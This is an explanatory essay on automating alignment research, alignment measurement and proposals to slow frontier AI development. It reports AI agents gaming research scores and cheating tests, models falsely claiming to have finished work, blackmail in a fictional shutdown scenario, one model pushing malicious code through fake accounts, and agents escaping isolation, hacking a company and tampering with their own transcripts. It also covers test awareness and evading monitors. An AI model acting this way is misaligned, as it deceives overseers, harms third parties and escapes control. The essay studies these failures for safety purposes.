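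Several writers expect AI's help with alignment research to come late. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will speed up tenfold before most areas of safety research do. According to *Some thoughts on automating alignment research*, superintelligence will be only months or years away by the time AI makes alignment research more than three times as fast. If AI works ten times as fast as people, a threefold speed-up requires AI that can do about three-quarters of alignment research. Such an AI could probably also improve capabilities a great deal.

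One response is to start with what AI can already do. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* distinguishes automating a process that people have designed from automating research itself, including having the ideas. It says AI can take over many such processes today, but is much more sceptical that current systems can do the research.

Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) sets the goal of building an AI system that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Carlsmith argues that this can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence would meet the goal. It might also be easier, so people might be able to build such a system and have it help with the rest of the alignment problem even if they couldn't solve the whole problem alone.

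### Why alignment research is harder to check

The plan depends heavily on how well people can check the alignment research that AI systems produce. If people can tell good work from bad, they can train the systems to do more of the good work. Otherwise, training may reward research that only looks convincing.

Some research aims to improve a number, such as a model's accuracy at predicting text, and anyone can see whether it has improved. Other research resembles ordinary science. In 2025, for example, an experiment showed that training a model to write insecure code could make it misaligned more broadly. People have to interpret such a result, but they can test their interpretations with further experiments. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating both. He worries more about what he calls conceptual research, which people can check only by thinking and arguing about it, as in philosophy.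 For example, alignment researchers have to decide whether a safety argument has missed an important danger, and Carlsmith thinks humans have a weak record on such questions.

Poor checking would slow capabilities research too. Models already cheat on coding tasks, and an AI system might endorse a company's bad plan for its next model because the people who wrote it like it. Such mistakes cost companies money, so Carlsmith expects them to try hard to find better ways of checking AI's work, which alignment researchers could also use. He adds that alignment experiments often need less compute than capabilities experiments. This would be a considerable advantage if a shortage of chips limits how fast research can go.

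Carlsmith does not find this fully reassuring. A company that discovers a flaw in a training run can try again, but a flaw in the safety case for a dangerous system might leave no second chance. Companies might also automate AI research before sciences such as biology, so the methods for checking less measurable work could arrive after most of the explosion was over. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* pointed out that capabilities research ultimately has objective tests, such as revenue, whereas people have to evaluate alignment using their own fallible judgement.

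*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) argues that automation will probably speed up capabilities much more than alignment. Frontier models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, rose from about 20% in 2024 to over 85% by early 2026. No comparable test exists for qualities such as not seeking power, which are hard even to define. Models can also recognise a test and behave better during it. When Anthropic examined the internals of Claude Mythos Preview, it found signs in 29% of transcripts that the model recognised it was being tested, although the model mentioned this in only about 1%. Alignment researchers also have to answer questions that capabilities researchers can mostly avoid, such as what an AI should do when the people in charge of it give conflicting instructions.

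Lermen overstates the contrast with alignment when he says models can't fake high performance at tasks like programming, since many solutions that pass SWE-bench would not satisfy human maintainers. But code that doesn't work usually fails when people use it, whereas a model that behaves well only during tests might give no warning before it misbehaves. The evidence supports Lermen's claim that alignment is harder to measure, but nobody has yet measured how much smaller a speedup automation would give alignment research than tasks like programming.

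To address the measurement problem, Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental part of alignment research first, then using it to improve how the rest is checked. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data. Physicists from other fields would then try to reproduce those results with the AI's help, using some method of scalable oversight. If they usually got the right answers, the method would have helped them judge work beyond their own expertise. Researchers could run many such tests quickly if AI did most of the work. But the tests would be less informative about an AI that was scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a goal of its own, because it could help honestly with string theory and then sabotage the research that mattered to that goal.

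### Anthropic's nine automated researchers

In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), an experiment in which AI agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model to supervise it. The weaker model stands in for people who have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. This alignment problem has a clear numerical score, and the Superalignment team had studied it in 2023. Leike, who had moved to Anthropic, was a co-author of the new paper.

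In weak-to-strong training, the weak model labels a set of examples and makes many mistakes. Researchers then train the strong model on those labels. If it merely copied its teacher, it would repeat the mistakes. But it may already know more than its teacher, and a good training method can draw that knowledge out. The score, called performance gap recovered (PGR), measures how well a method does this:

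PGR = (student − teacher) ÷ (student trained on correct labels − teacher).

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the answers right, and the student would get 80% right after training on correct labels. If the student gets 75% right after training on the teacher's flawed labels, the PGR is 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days. They proposed their own ideas, wrote the code, trained the models and shared their findings. Their 800 hours of combined work cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. They made faster progress when each started from a different research direction. Otherwise most of them soon settled on the same few ideas.

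The comparison gave the agents several advantages. They could invent new methods, while the two researchers were adapting known ones, and they had several times as many working hours. They could also submit unlimited answers for scoring and keep the best, so some of the 0.97 may be luck. Even so, the gap is very large for such a cheap project.

The agents also found several ways to raise their scores without solving the problem:

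- On mathematics questions, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct. On programming questions, they worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models tended to be right.
- They trained the same method many times with different random starting points and kept the luckiest result.
- They changed one answer at a time and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label.
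- They ran the programs they were supposed to judge, bypassing both the teacher and the student.

Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of this, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was very strict, such as ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. People could recognise these tricks, but if a more capable AI found a subtler one, its developers might mistake it for a discovery.

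The agents' best method also worked on new mathematics and programming data, but another worked only on the mathematics. When Anthropic tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 in its production training system, it improved the score by half a point, which was too little to distinguish from noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they did not adapt the method well enough, but they also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular data and models. They conclude that people should now concentrate on designing tests that AI agents can optimise for without cheating.

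### Ten problems with measurable progress

An August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), tried to broaden the tests by covering ten common problems, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce one problem at a time by training a small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. Each method's score combined three to five tests, and a method earned points only if it improved the model on all of them. A separate check rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

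On all ten problems, the agents' best method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements mostly held up in open-ended conversations where another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour, and in models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimised for only one test, the improvement did not carry over. This suggests that varied tests can prevent some of the narrow tricks seen in the earlier experiment.

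Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the problems, giving each up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on every problem, and the agents took about six hours on average to do so. However, the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. So even if the researchers would have won with more time, agents could cheaply test many ideas for them to refine.

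The study included a small trial of one AI model aligning another that was slightly more capable. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the released model. The result is encouraging, but Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that audit, which inflates the score. The two models were only two points apart on the ECI, less than half the gain from one doubling of algorithmic efficiency. In an intelligence explosion, each model might have to align a successor much further ahead of it.

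The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the cheating attempts produced a winning method, but the researchers warn that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

Much alignment work is therefore measurable, and AI can already do some of it well. But the agents could test hundreds of ideas only because each test took half an hour. Some dangerous behaviour might appear only when an AI works on its own for days, and other problems may be too new or rare to have a test. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities because feedback on it is harder to get.

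### How honest AI researchers could mislead people

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that AI systems doing alignment research could produce a convincing but wrong case that a dangerous system is safe, even if they never try to deceive anyone. The paper considers a sequence of AI systems in which each one works with people to study the next. Together they produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next system is not scheming. If the risk looks low enough, the company deploys that system, which then helps assess its successor.

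Researchers can't safely test a powerful AI by giving it a real chance to do serious harm, so they have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results imply. Bowkis and colleagues think human judgement about these questions is systematically flawed. An AI trained on human approval learns to produce work that people approve of, so its remaining errors will tend to be ones people miss.

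AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would make. An AI doing alignment research might put its test in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it was being tested. A reviewer could spot that. But models can recognise who wrote a text from very subtle clues, so a model might recognise an AI-written test from clues that no reviewer would think to check.

Today's models already misreport their work. On impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. People currently catch most of these errors fairly easily, but catching them will be harder if AI takes on work that is harder to check.

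An assessment could be wrong even if every study in it was sound, because the studies might share an assumption. Suppose that people start out thinking there is a 50% chance that a new system is scheming. They have ten studies, each of which always clears an honest system and clears a schemer half the time. If the studies are independent, a schemer would pass all ten only once in 1,024 cases, so ten good results reduce the estimated risk to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption and would clear any system. The probability that a schemer passes becomes

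0.9 × (1/1,024) + 0.1 ≈ 0.101,

and the risk after ten good results is 0.101 ÷ 1.101, or about 9%. That is more than ninety times the first estimate. A thousand more studies with the same assumption would leave the risk at about 9%.

Using AIs as researchers could make this problem worse because copies of one model share many of the same blind spots. They could also produce too many studies for anyone to trace all the connections between them. Using models from different companies might help, but those models also learn from much of the same text and from human reviewers with similar biases.

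Most sciences eventually correct their mistakes. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity changed their minds. Alignment researchers might not get the same chance, because a company could deploy a misaligned system before anyone found the error.

Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions, and both bring back problems that OpenAI hoped to solve in 2023. Developers could train AI on research tasks that people can check, and rely on it to generalise to tasks they can't. For example, an AI might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, but this would help only to the extent that those tests measure honesty. Or developers could use scalable oversight to break a hard question into easier ones. In a debate between two AI systems, a person might only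 have to judge the point on which the disagreement depends. But some of the smaller questions would still require difficult judgement, and existing methods don't properly account for pieces of evidence that rest on the same assumptions.

The argument shows that careful review of each study is not enough. Bowkis and colleagues also consider it likely that AI researchers would make more undetected errors than human ones, but the argument doesn't establish this and they have not measured it. They suggest tests, such as giving AI agents the records of a research project that ended after the agents' training data did, then comparing the agents' conclusions with the known result. Another team could hide errors in a collection of papers and count how many of the errors reviewers find with AI help.

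### Institutions, compute and human review

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a 2026 position paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, criticises the idea that alignment research will become more productive as AI becomes more capable and more dangerous. Some researchers and forecasters have concluded from this idea that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. The paper argues that structural barriers are the main obstacle to alignment research, and that useful automated alignment research depends on building institutional capacity.

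The history of the Superalignment team supports this. According to Kahn's sources, once Sutskever was gone, nobody on the team had enough influence to win arguments over compute. More intelligent researchers, human or AI, could have met the same refusals. But Anthropic's nine agents made a good deal of progress on a well-defined problem for $18,000. Institutions probably matter less for cheap experiments with a clear score than for expensive ones, or for deciding whether the evidence justifies releasing a model. A company that waited for better AI before setting up a way to make those decisions would lose time it could use now.

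People also have to review the work, and AI already produces far more of it than they can read. Lermen estimates that ten thousand AI researchers would produce about 10¹² tokens a day, roughly ten thousand times what a thousand people could read working full-time. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. Its automated monitors flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people reviewed about 50 of them. The monitors flagged only one or two transcripts in every thousand, so people reviewed at most about one in a million of all transcripts.

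Such a small share could be enough if the monitors reliably chose the worst cases. But the monitors are AI models too, and if they share the agents' blind spots, people would never see the errors that matter most.

Companies also have a strong incentive to reduce human involvement. Claude sessions at Anthropic spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person. Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Pistillo and colleagues expect companies to start handing major decisions to AI soon, such as whether to release a model. They warn that a misaligned agent with that authority could approve wasteful safety experiments or steer research towards AI designs that are harder to monitor.

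Outsiders can't tell whether alignment receives a growing share of this AI labour. Anthropic dropped a plan for METR to check how the company divides its compute, and OpenAI's 20% pledge was so vague that even the team relying on it couldn't calculate the amount. To make a similar promise credible, a company could commit to a specific amount of compute each year, say which work counts as alignment research, and report how much compute that work used.

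## 2026: what alignment methods can and cannot yet do

If companies reported how much compute they spend on alignment, outsiders would know how hard they were trying, but not whether alignment was keeping pace with capabilities. In practice, keeping pace could mean that good behaviour learned in training carries over to new situations, that people outside the company can confirm a model is aligned, and that the argument for a model's safety rests on its alignment rather than on the model being too weak to do much harm.

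### Teaching a model why blackmail is wrong

In 2025 Anthropic found that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI agent learns from a company's emails that it is about to be shut down and that the man responsible is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes tried to blackmail him.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced this mainly to a gap in training in *Teaching Claude Why*. Claude 4's alignment training consisted almost entirely of conversations, but in the dilemmas the model could use tools and act. The model seems to have treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in fiction often do. It misbehaved more often when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude.

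The researchers then trained Claude Sonnet 4 further in different ways. The table shows how often it misbehaved afterwards, averaged over dilemmas that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Examples in the extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| An AI resists similar temptations | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
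| An AI resists them and reasons about its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples of the same kind | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| An AI advises people on their own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About zero |

Training on dilemmas like those in the test lowered the score but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, partly this way. It almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5.

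The advice examples carried over better. In them, a person could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or evading oversight, and the AI helps them think it through. The model trained on these examples also did best in an audit, despite being trained on far less text. The quality of the reasoning mattered a great deal. The misbehaviour rate was 19% when the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

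Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment, this training cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. But the trained models, like Opus 4.5, answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, so they had not fully adopted the character.

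### How far good behaviour carries over

Some situations differ much more than others from what a model was trained on. *Broadening the training set for alignment* gives the example of a network that learns to recognise forks. A new fork of a familiar design is only slightly new to the network, but a two-tined wooden fork seen from below through a transparent table is very new. Most tests of AI models are like the fork of a familiar design. Training a chatbot and hoping that it will still behave well when running the world is more like relying on the network to recognise the wooden fork.

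Going from giving advice to resisting temptation is a real but fairly short step. Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, was less encouraging in December. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who selected the methods that worked best on one family of tests. But a company can't assume that its next method will generalize just because training on advice did.

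Other experiments with documents have given mixed results. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the principles they should follow, then gave them ordinary alignment training. This substantially reduced misbehaviour in dilemmas like Anthropic's. Two models with identical later training could end up with different values, depending on the documents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that a similar method worked on questions close to the documents but not in realistic conversations and agent tasks. In those settings, models trained on documents about aligned AI scored about the same as models trained on documents about misaligned AI. The teams used different models and tests, so it is hard to tell which details led to the different results.

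After the progress on blackmail, researchers at Anthropic looked for other failures in simulated workplaces and found agents that altered records or hid a code change. A more serious failure occurred in a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute tested Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated network, with internet access on and some safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to press a developer to approve malicious code. The institute said no harm resulted.

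The institute later replayed the scenario and published the results in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, uninvolved person did not make it attack less often. Yet when asked separately, it often called such an attack harmful. Anthropic had used the methods of Kutasov and colleagues on every released model since Opus 4.5, so Mythos 5 had presumably been trained with them too.

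### Why a good score is hard to trust

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also more often produced text identifying it as a test. Better training and awareness of the test would produce the same score, and XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about which explains the improvement.

A similar doubt arose about Sonnet 4.5 when its rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests unexpectedly fell to 0%, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Training on similar dilemmas may explain part of the fall, but the model may also have recognised that it was being tested. Lindsey's team therefore altered the model's internal activity during an audit to make it less aware of being tested. Outside evaluators would need access to the model's internals to do the same.

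Evaluators can also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but training can make this reasoning less revealing. If a company penalises a model for writing that it is taking a shortcut, the model may learn to stop mentioning shortcuts but still take just as many. Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* lists exposure of written reasoning to grading as one of the problems covered in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report.

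Written reasoning could become less useful for monitoring even if no company penalised it, because models are getting better at solving problems without writing down the steps. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. He also reports that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less informative to monitors than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute concluded in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

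Lindsey's team has responded by shifting its focus from a long-term effort to explain fully how neural networks work toward research that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. This research includes monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. Such monitors could help Anthropic notice bad intentions that a model does not write down, but outsiders would need a way to check the monitors as well as the model.

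### A safety case that depends on weak models

In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) judged the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026, Anthropic called the risk from misalignment low. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them do harm unnoticed, and very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. It also argues that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from milder or better-known problems, but would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent one if a model had that severe, hidden kind of misalignment.

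Anthropic also lists ways the argument could fail. Models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, gain them suddenly as they grow, or recognise tests more often than it thinks.

METR reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

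METR's review was fairly brief and relied only on evidence from the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR expects better access in future reviews. With more access, METR might find stronger evidence of alignment, but it could also find more problems.

A safety case that depends on weak models gets worse as the models improve, even if their alignment stays the same. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, a 2% chance that such a model could carry out a catastrophic plan, and a 50% chance that safeguards would fail to stop it. The risk is

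0.05 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.0005,

or 0.05%. If a later model has an 80% chance of being able to carry out the plan, the risk rises to 2%, which is forty times as high. To bring it back to 0.05% with the same safeguards, researchers would have to reduce the chance of a hidden goal from 5% to about one in 800. They would also need evidence strong enough to tell those two levels apart.

These numbers are invented, but the problem would be especially serious in an intelligence explosion. Capabilities could advance enough within months to remove the main reason for thinking a model safe, before anyone had developed a better reason.

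### Why some alignment researchers are encouraged

Several people working on these problems still think alignment is going fairly well. Kutasov and colleagues, including Jan Leike, the former co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team, describe Opus 4.5 as far safer than Opus 4. They expect their methods to keep working as Anthropic scales up future Claude models, and hope other companies can use the methods too.

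Researchers have some good evidence of progress. They found a plausible cause for a dangerous behaviour, tested it, and greatly reduced the behaviour with training that did not resemble the test. Their methods also worked better together than separately. Chen and colleagues showed that AI agents can now find ways to reduce common alignment failures. If the blackmail in 2025 counts as evidence that alignment is hard, its near disappearance counts as evidence against that.

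In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic also called most existing models "pretty well aligned". If he had to choose, he would probably prefer what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection to what an average person would want. But he remained very worried about future systems.

Kutasov and colleagues write that aligning superintelligent models "is still an unsolved problem". They do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating, and their audits cannot rule out that Opus 4.5 would take catastrophic action in some situation. Alignment methods have made real progress, but mostly on behaviour that people can recognise, in models not yet powerful enough for alignment failures to be catastrophic.

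### Why alignment has no single rate of progress

Many capability tests fit roughly on one scale, which let METR estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Alignment has no such scale. Researchers can measure common alignment failures, but Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) calls it "enormously challenging" to measure the success of alignment research.

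Misbehaviour fell from 22% to about zero across three kinds of dilemma, but this is weak evidence about the rate of progress, because direct training produced nearly the same fall without helping much elsewhere. A lower score can also mean that a model has recognised the test or stopped mentioning what it does. Averaging many such scores would not remove errors they share.

Rare failures are a separate problem because they are hard to rule out by testing. If a model misbehaves in none of *n* independent tests, researchers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. So 300 clean tests show only that the rate is probably below 1%. At a 1% failure rate, if Anthropic's roughly 30,000 agents each did one task, about 300 would misbehave. To show that the rate is below one in a million, researchers would need about three million clean tests that closely resembled real use, and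 no set of tests can cover situations nobody has thought of.

Companies could at least measure how long they take to fix a failure after finding it. Claude 4 came out in May 2025, and Opus 4.5, which scored zero on the blackmail tests and did much better elsewhere, followed six months later, in November. At the doubled pace METR estimated for 2026, models would advance as much during another six-month repair as they would have in a year at the old rate. Researchers would have to finish the repair in three months to limit that progress to what it was between May and November 2025.

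## 2026: proposals to slow AI research so that safety work can catch up

If alignment researchers can't finish a repair in half the time, slowing capabilities research would give them longer to do it. Suppose again that automation makes capabilities research ten times as fast and alignment research only 1.8 times as fast. Capabilities research then speeds up 5.5 times as much as alignment research. Doubling the speed of the alignment work that still needs people would lower that ratio to 3. Halving the speed of capabilities research would lower it to 2.75 and require no new staff or methods.

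The feedback loop is a natural place to slow down, because AI's growing contribution to AI research could keep the pace rising. Restricting that contribution doesn't stop the public from using finished models. A company can also keep a new model out of capabilities research while using it to study alignment.

### From a staff letter to a delayed training run

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a public letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and the number later rose to 1,386. The signatories wrote that the companies could be close to automating AI research, and that competition put each company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for an immediate one. Ilya Sutskever, who formerly co-led OpenAI's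 Superalignment team, also signed. One signatory wrote that people should build these tools before they need them, and another warned that pacing would work only internationally and that a bad version could make things worse.

An incident at OpenAI made the worry more concrete. Chan and colleagues report that about 1,200 of the company's internal agents, each assigned to hacking tests in isolation, coordinated through a makeshift message board. The agents got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that by 18 August OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach its "critical"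 threshold for hacking ability.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He gave two reasons: AI's growing role in building its successors, and the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents, no worse aligned but more capable, could take control of computers across the internet. He proposed three steps:

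1. Each company gives outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee.
2. Companies and governments in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Those governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step. According to Parekh (2026), *'All Together Now' in AI*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei the same day, while Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia had disagreed two days earlier.

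On 30 November, nearly three weeks after Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI-driven acceleration, Amodei outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make later models more capable. An agency could extend this wait substantially.

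Anthropic also took some steps alone. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also keep each new frontier model out of capabilities research for 14 days after training. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) pointed out that the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, which might matter more than the delay.

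### Four ways to slow the loop

Delaying a training run, as Anthropic did, does not stop the research behind it. Researchers can keep finding better algorithms and put them all into the run when it starts. The next model may then be a larger improvement over the previous one.

A company can instead train the model on schedule but wait before using it for research, which lengthens the generation time. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) describes how this could work. A developer would regularly save copies of a model during training and send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of each one. It could then use each copy only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90, because some problems, such as misbehaviour by large groups of agents, take longer to find. Training could continue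 during the wait, because a rule that also stopped training would give developers a reason to submit fewer copies for testing.

A third method is to cap how much capabilities may increase in a given period. Ord mentions monthly speed limits and forced pauses at certain capability levels. Either would require a measure of capabilities that companies could not easily manipulate. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had improved by some concrete standard.

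Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, conclude that even a simple limit on perplexity would help, but less than other proposals. Perplexity is hard to compare between companies, and it doesn't measure improvements that come after pretraining. Companies could also game the limit. For instance, they could build a very capable model that never used the letter Z, which would stay within the limit because it would do badly at predicting ordinary text.

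The fourth method moves compute from capabilities research to other work. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) give an example in which a company cuts capabilities research from 64% to 19% of its compute. The share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%, and the share for safety and other research that does not advance capabilities rises from 4% to 11%.

Cutting research compute could slow software progress sharply because experiments and AI researchers run on the same chips. If AI does nearly all the research, a company that cuts its research compute to a quarter can run only a quarter as many experiments and AI researchers. Under the CES formula, software progress would initially slow to a quarter of its former pace, however easily labour and compute could replace each other. The actual slowdown would probably be smaller because the company would drop its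 least useful experiments first.

*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) finds the case for compute caps about as good as the case for waiting periods, or slightly better. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more of its effect later. The paper concludes that using both would be best if it were politically feasible.

### Why a six-week delay gains only a few days

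The AI Futures Project used its model of AI takeoff to estimate the effect of Anthropic's steps. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days.

The main reason is that Anthropic's research continues. During the delay the company loses only the extra help it would have had from the new model. Suppose that model would have made research 5% faster. Six weeks without it would cost

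42 days × 0.05 = 2.1 days

of research at the current pace. The loss would be much larger if the next model were a big step forward. With a model that made research 50% faster, it would be 21 days, though the better algorithms in the delayed run would make up for some of that. Lifland thinks the project's model underestimates the delay, but only by a small amount.

A waiting period has a greater effect because it applies to every new model. Suppose research speed doubles every six months as AI improves. With a 60-day wait, a company always works with AI from two months earlier, so its research runs at roughly 80% of the speed it could have reached. With a 14-day wait, it runs at about 95%. The losses add up over successive models, so the total delay can be longer than the wait. But research continues during each wait, because the company still has its previous model, which is only slightly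 behind.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait throughout takeoff | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months until the same two points |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research from January 2027 | About a year until an intelligence explosion |

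Gould and Bostock (2026) got similar results in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They calculated that a 14-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 37 days, but they used the same model as Lifland, so their results do not independently confirm Lifland's estimates. All these figures are very uncertain, and Lifland's estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that it would apply to every small improvement in an AI model.

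Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. By these estimates, his proposed waiting period would provide only a few months. The repair that stopped Claude's blackmail took about six months, so the waiting period might not be long enough for even one repair like it.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is much harsher about the 14 days. He compares Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows down slightly when he ought to stop. Häggström optimistically supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement took off, in which case the 14-day waits would add up to only 12 weeks.

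### Public rules and an international deal

Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare in advance, because an intelligence explosion would move faster than normal policymaking. Their first priority is to find out what happens inside AI companies. Governments could require companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms improve, and how they divide spending among human staff, experiments and AI systems that do research. Independent inspectors could also test models before companies use them internally, or work inside the companies, as inspectors do at American nuclear plants.

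The second priority is to develop ways to steer and constrain an explosion. Governments could make further development depend on adequate safety measures, limit capability gains over a given period, or prepare to pause particular research jobs in data centres. They could use tax incentives, prizes and grants of compute to direct more work towards alignment. To reduce the risk of war, they could share incident reports and run war games that simulate an intelligence explosion.

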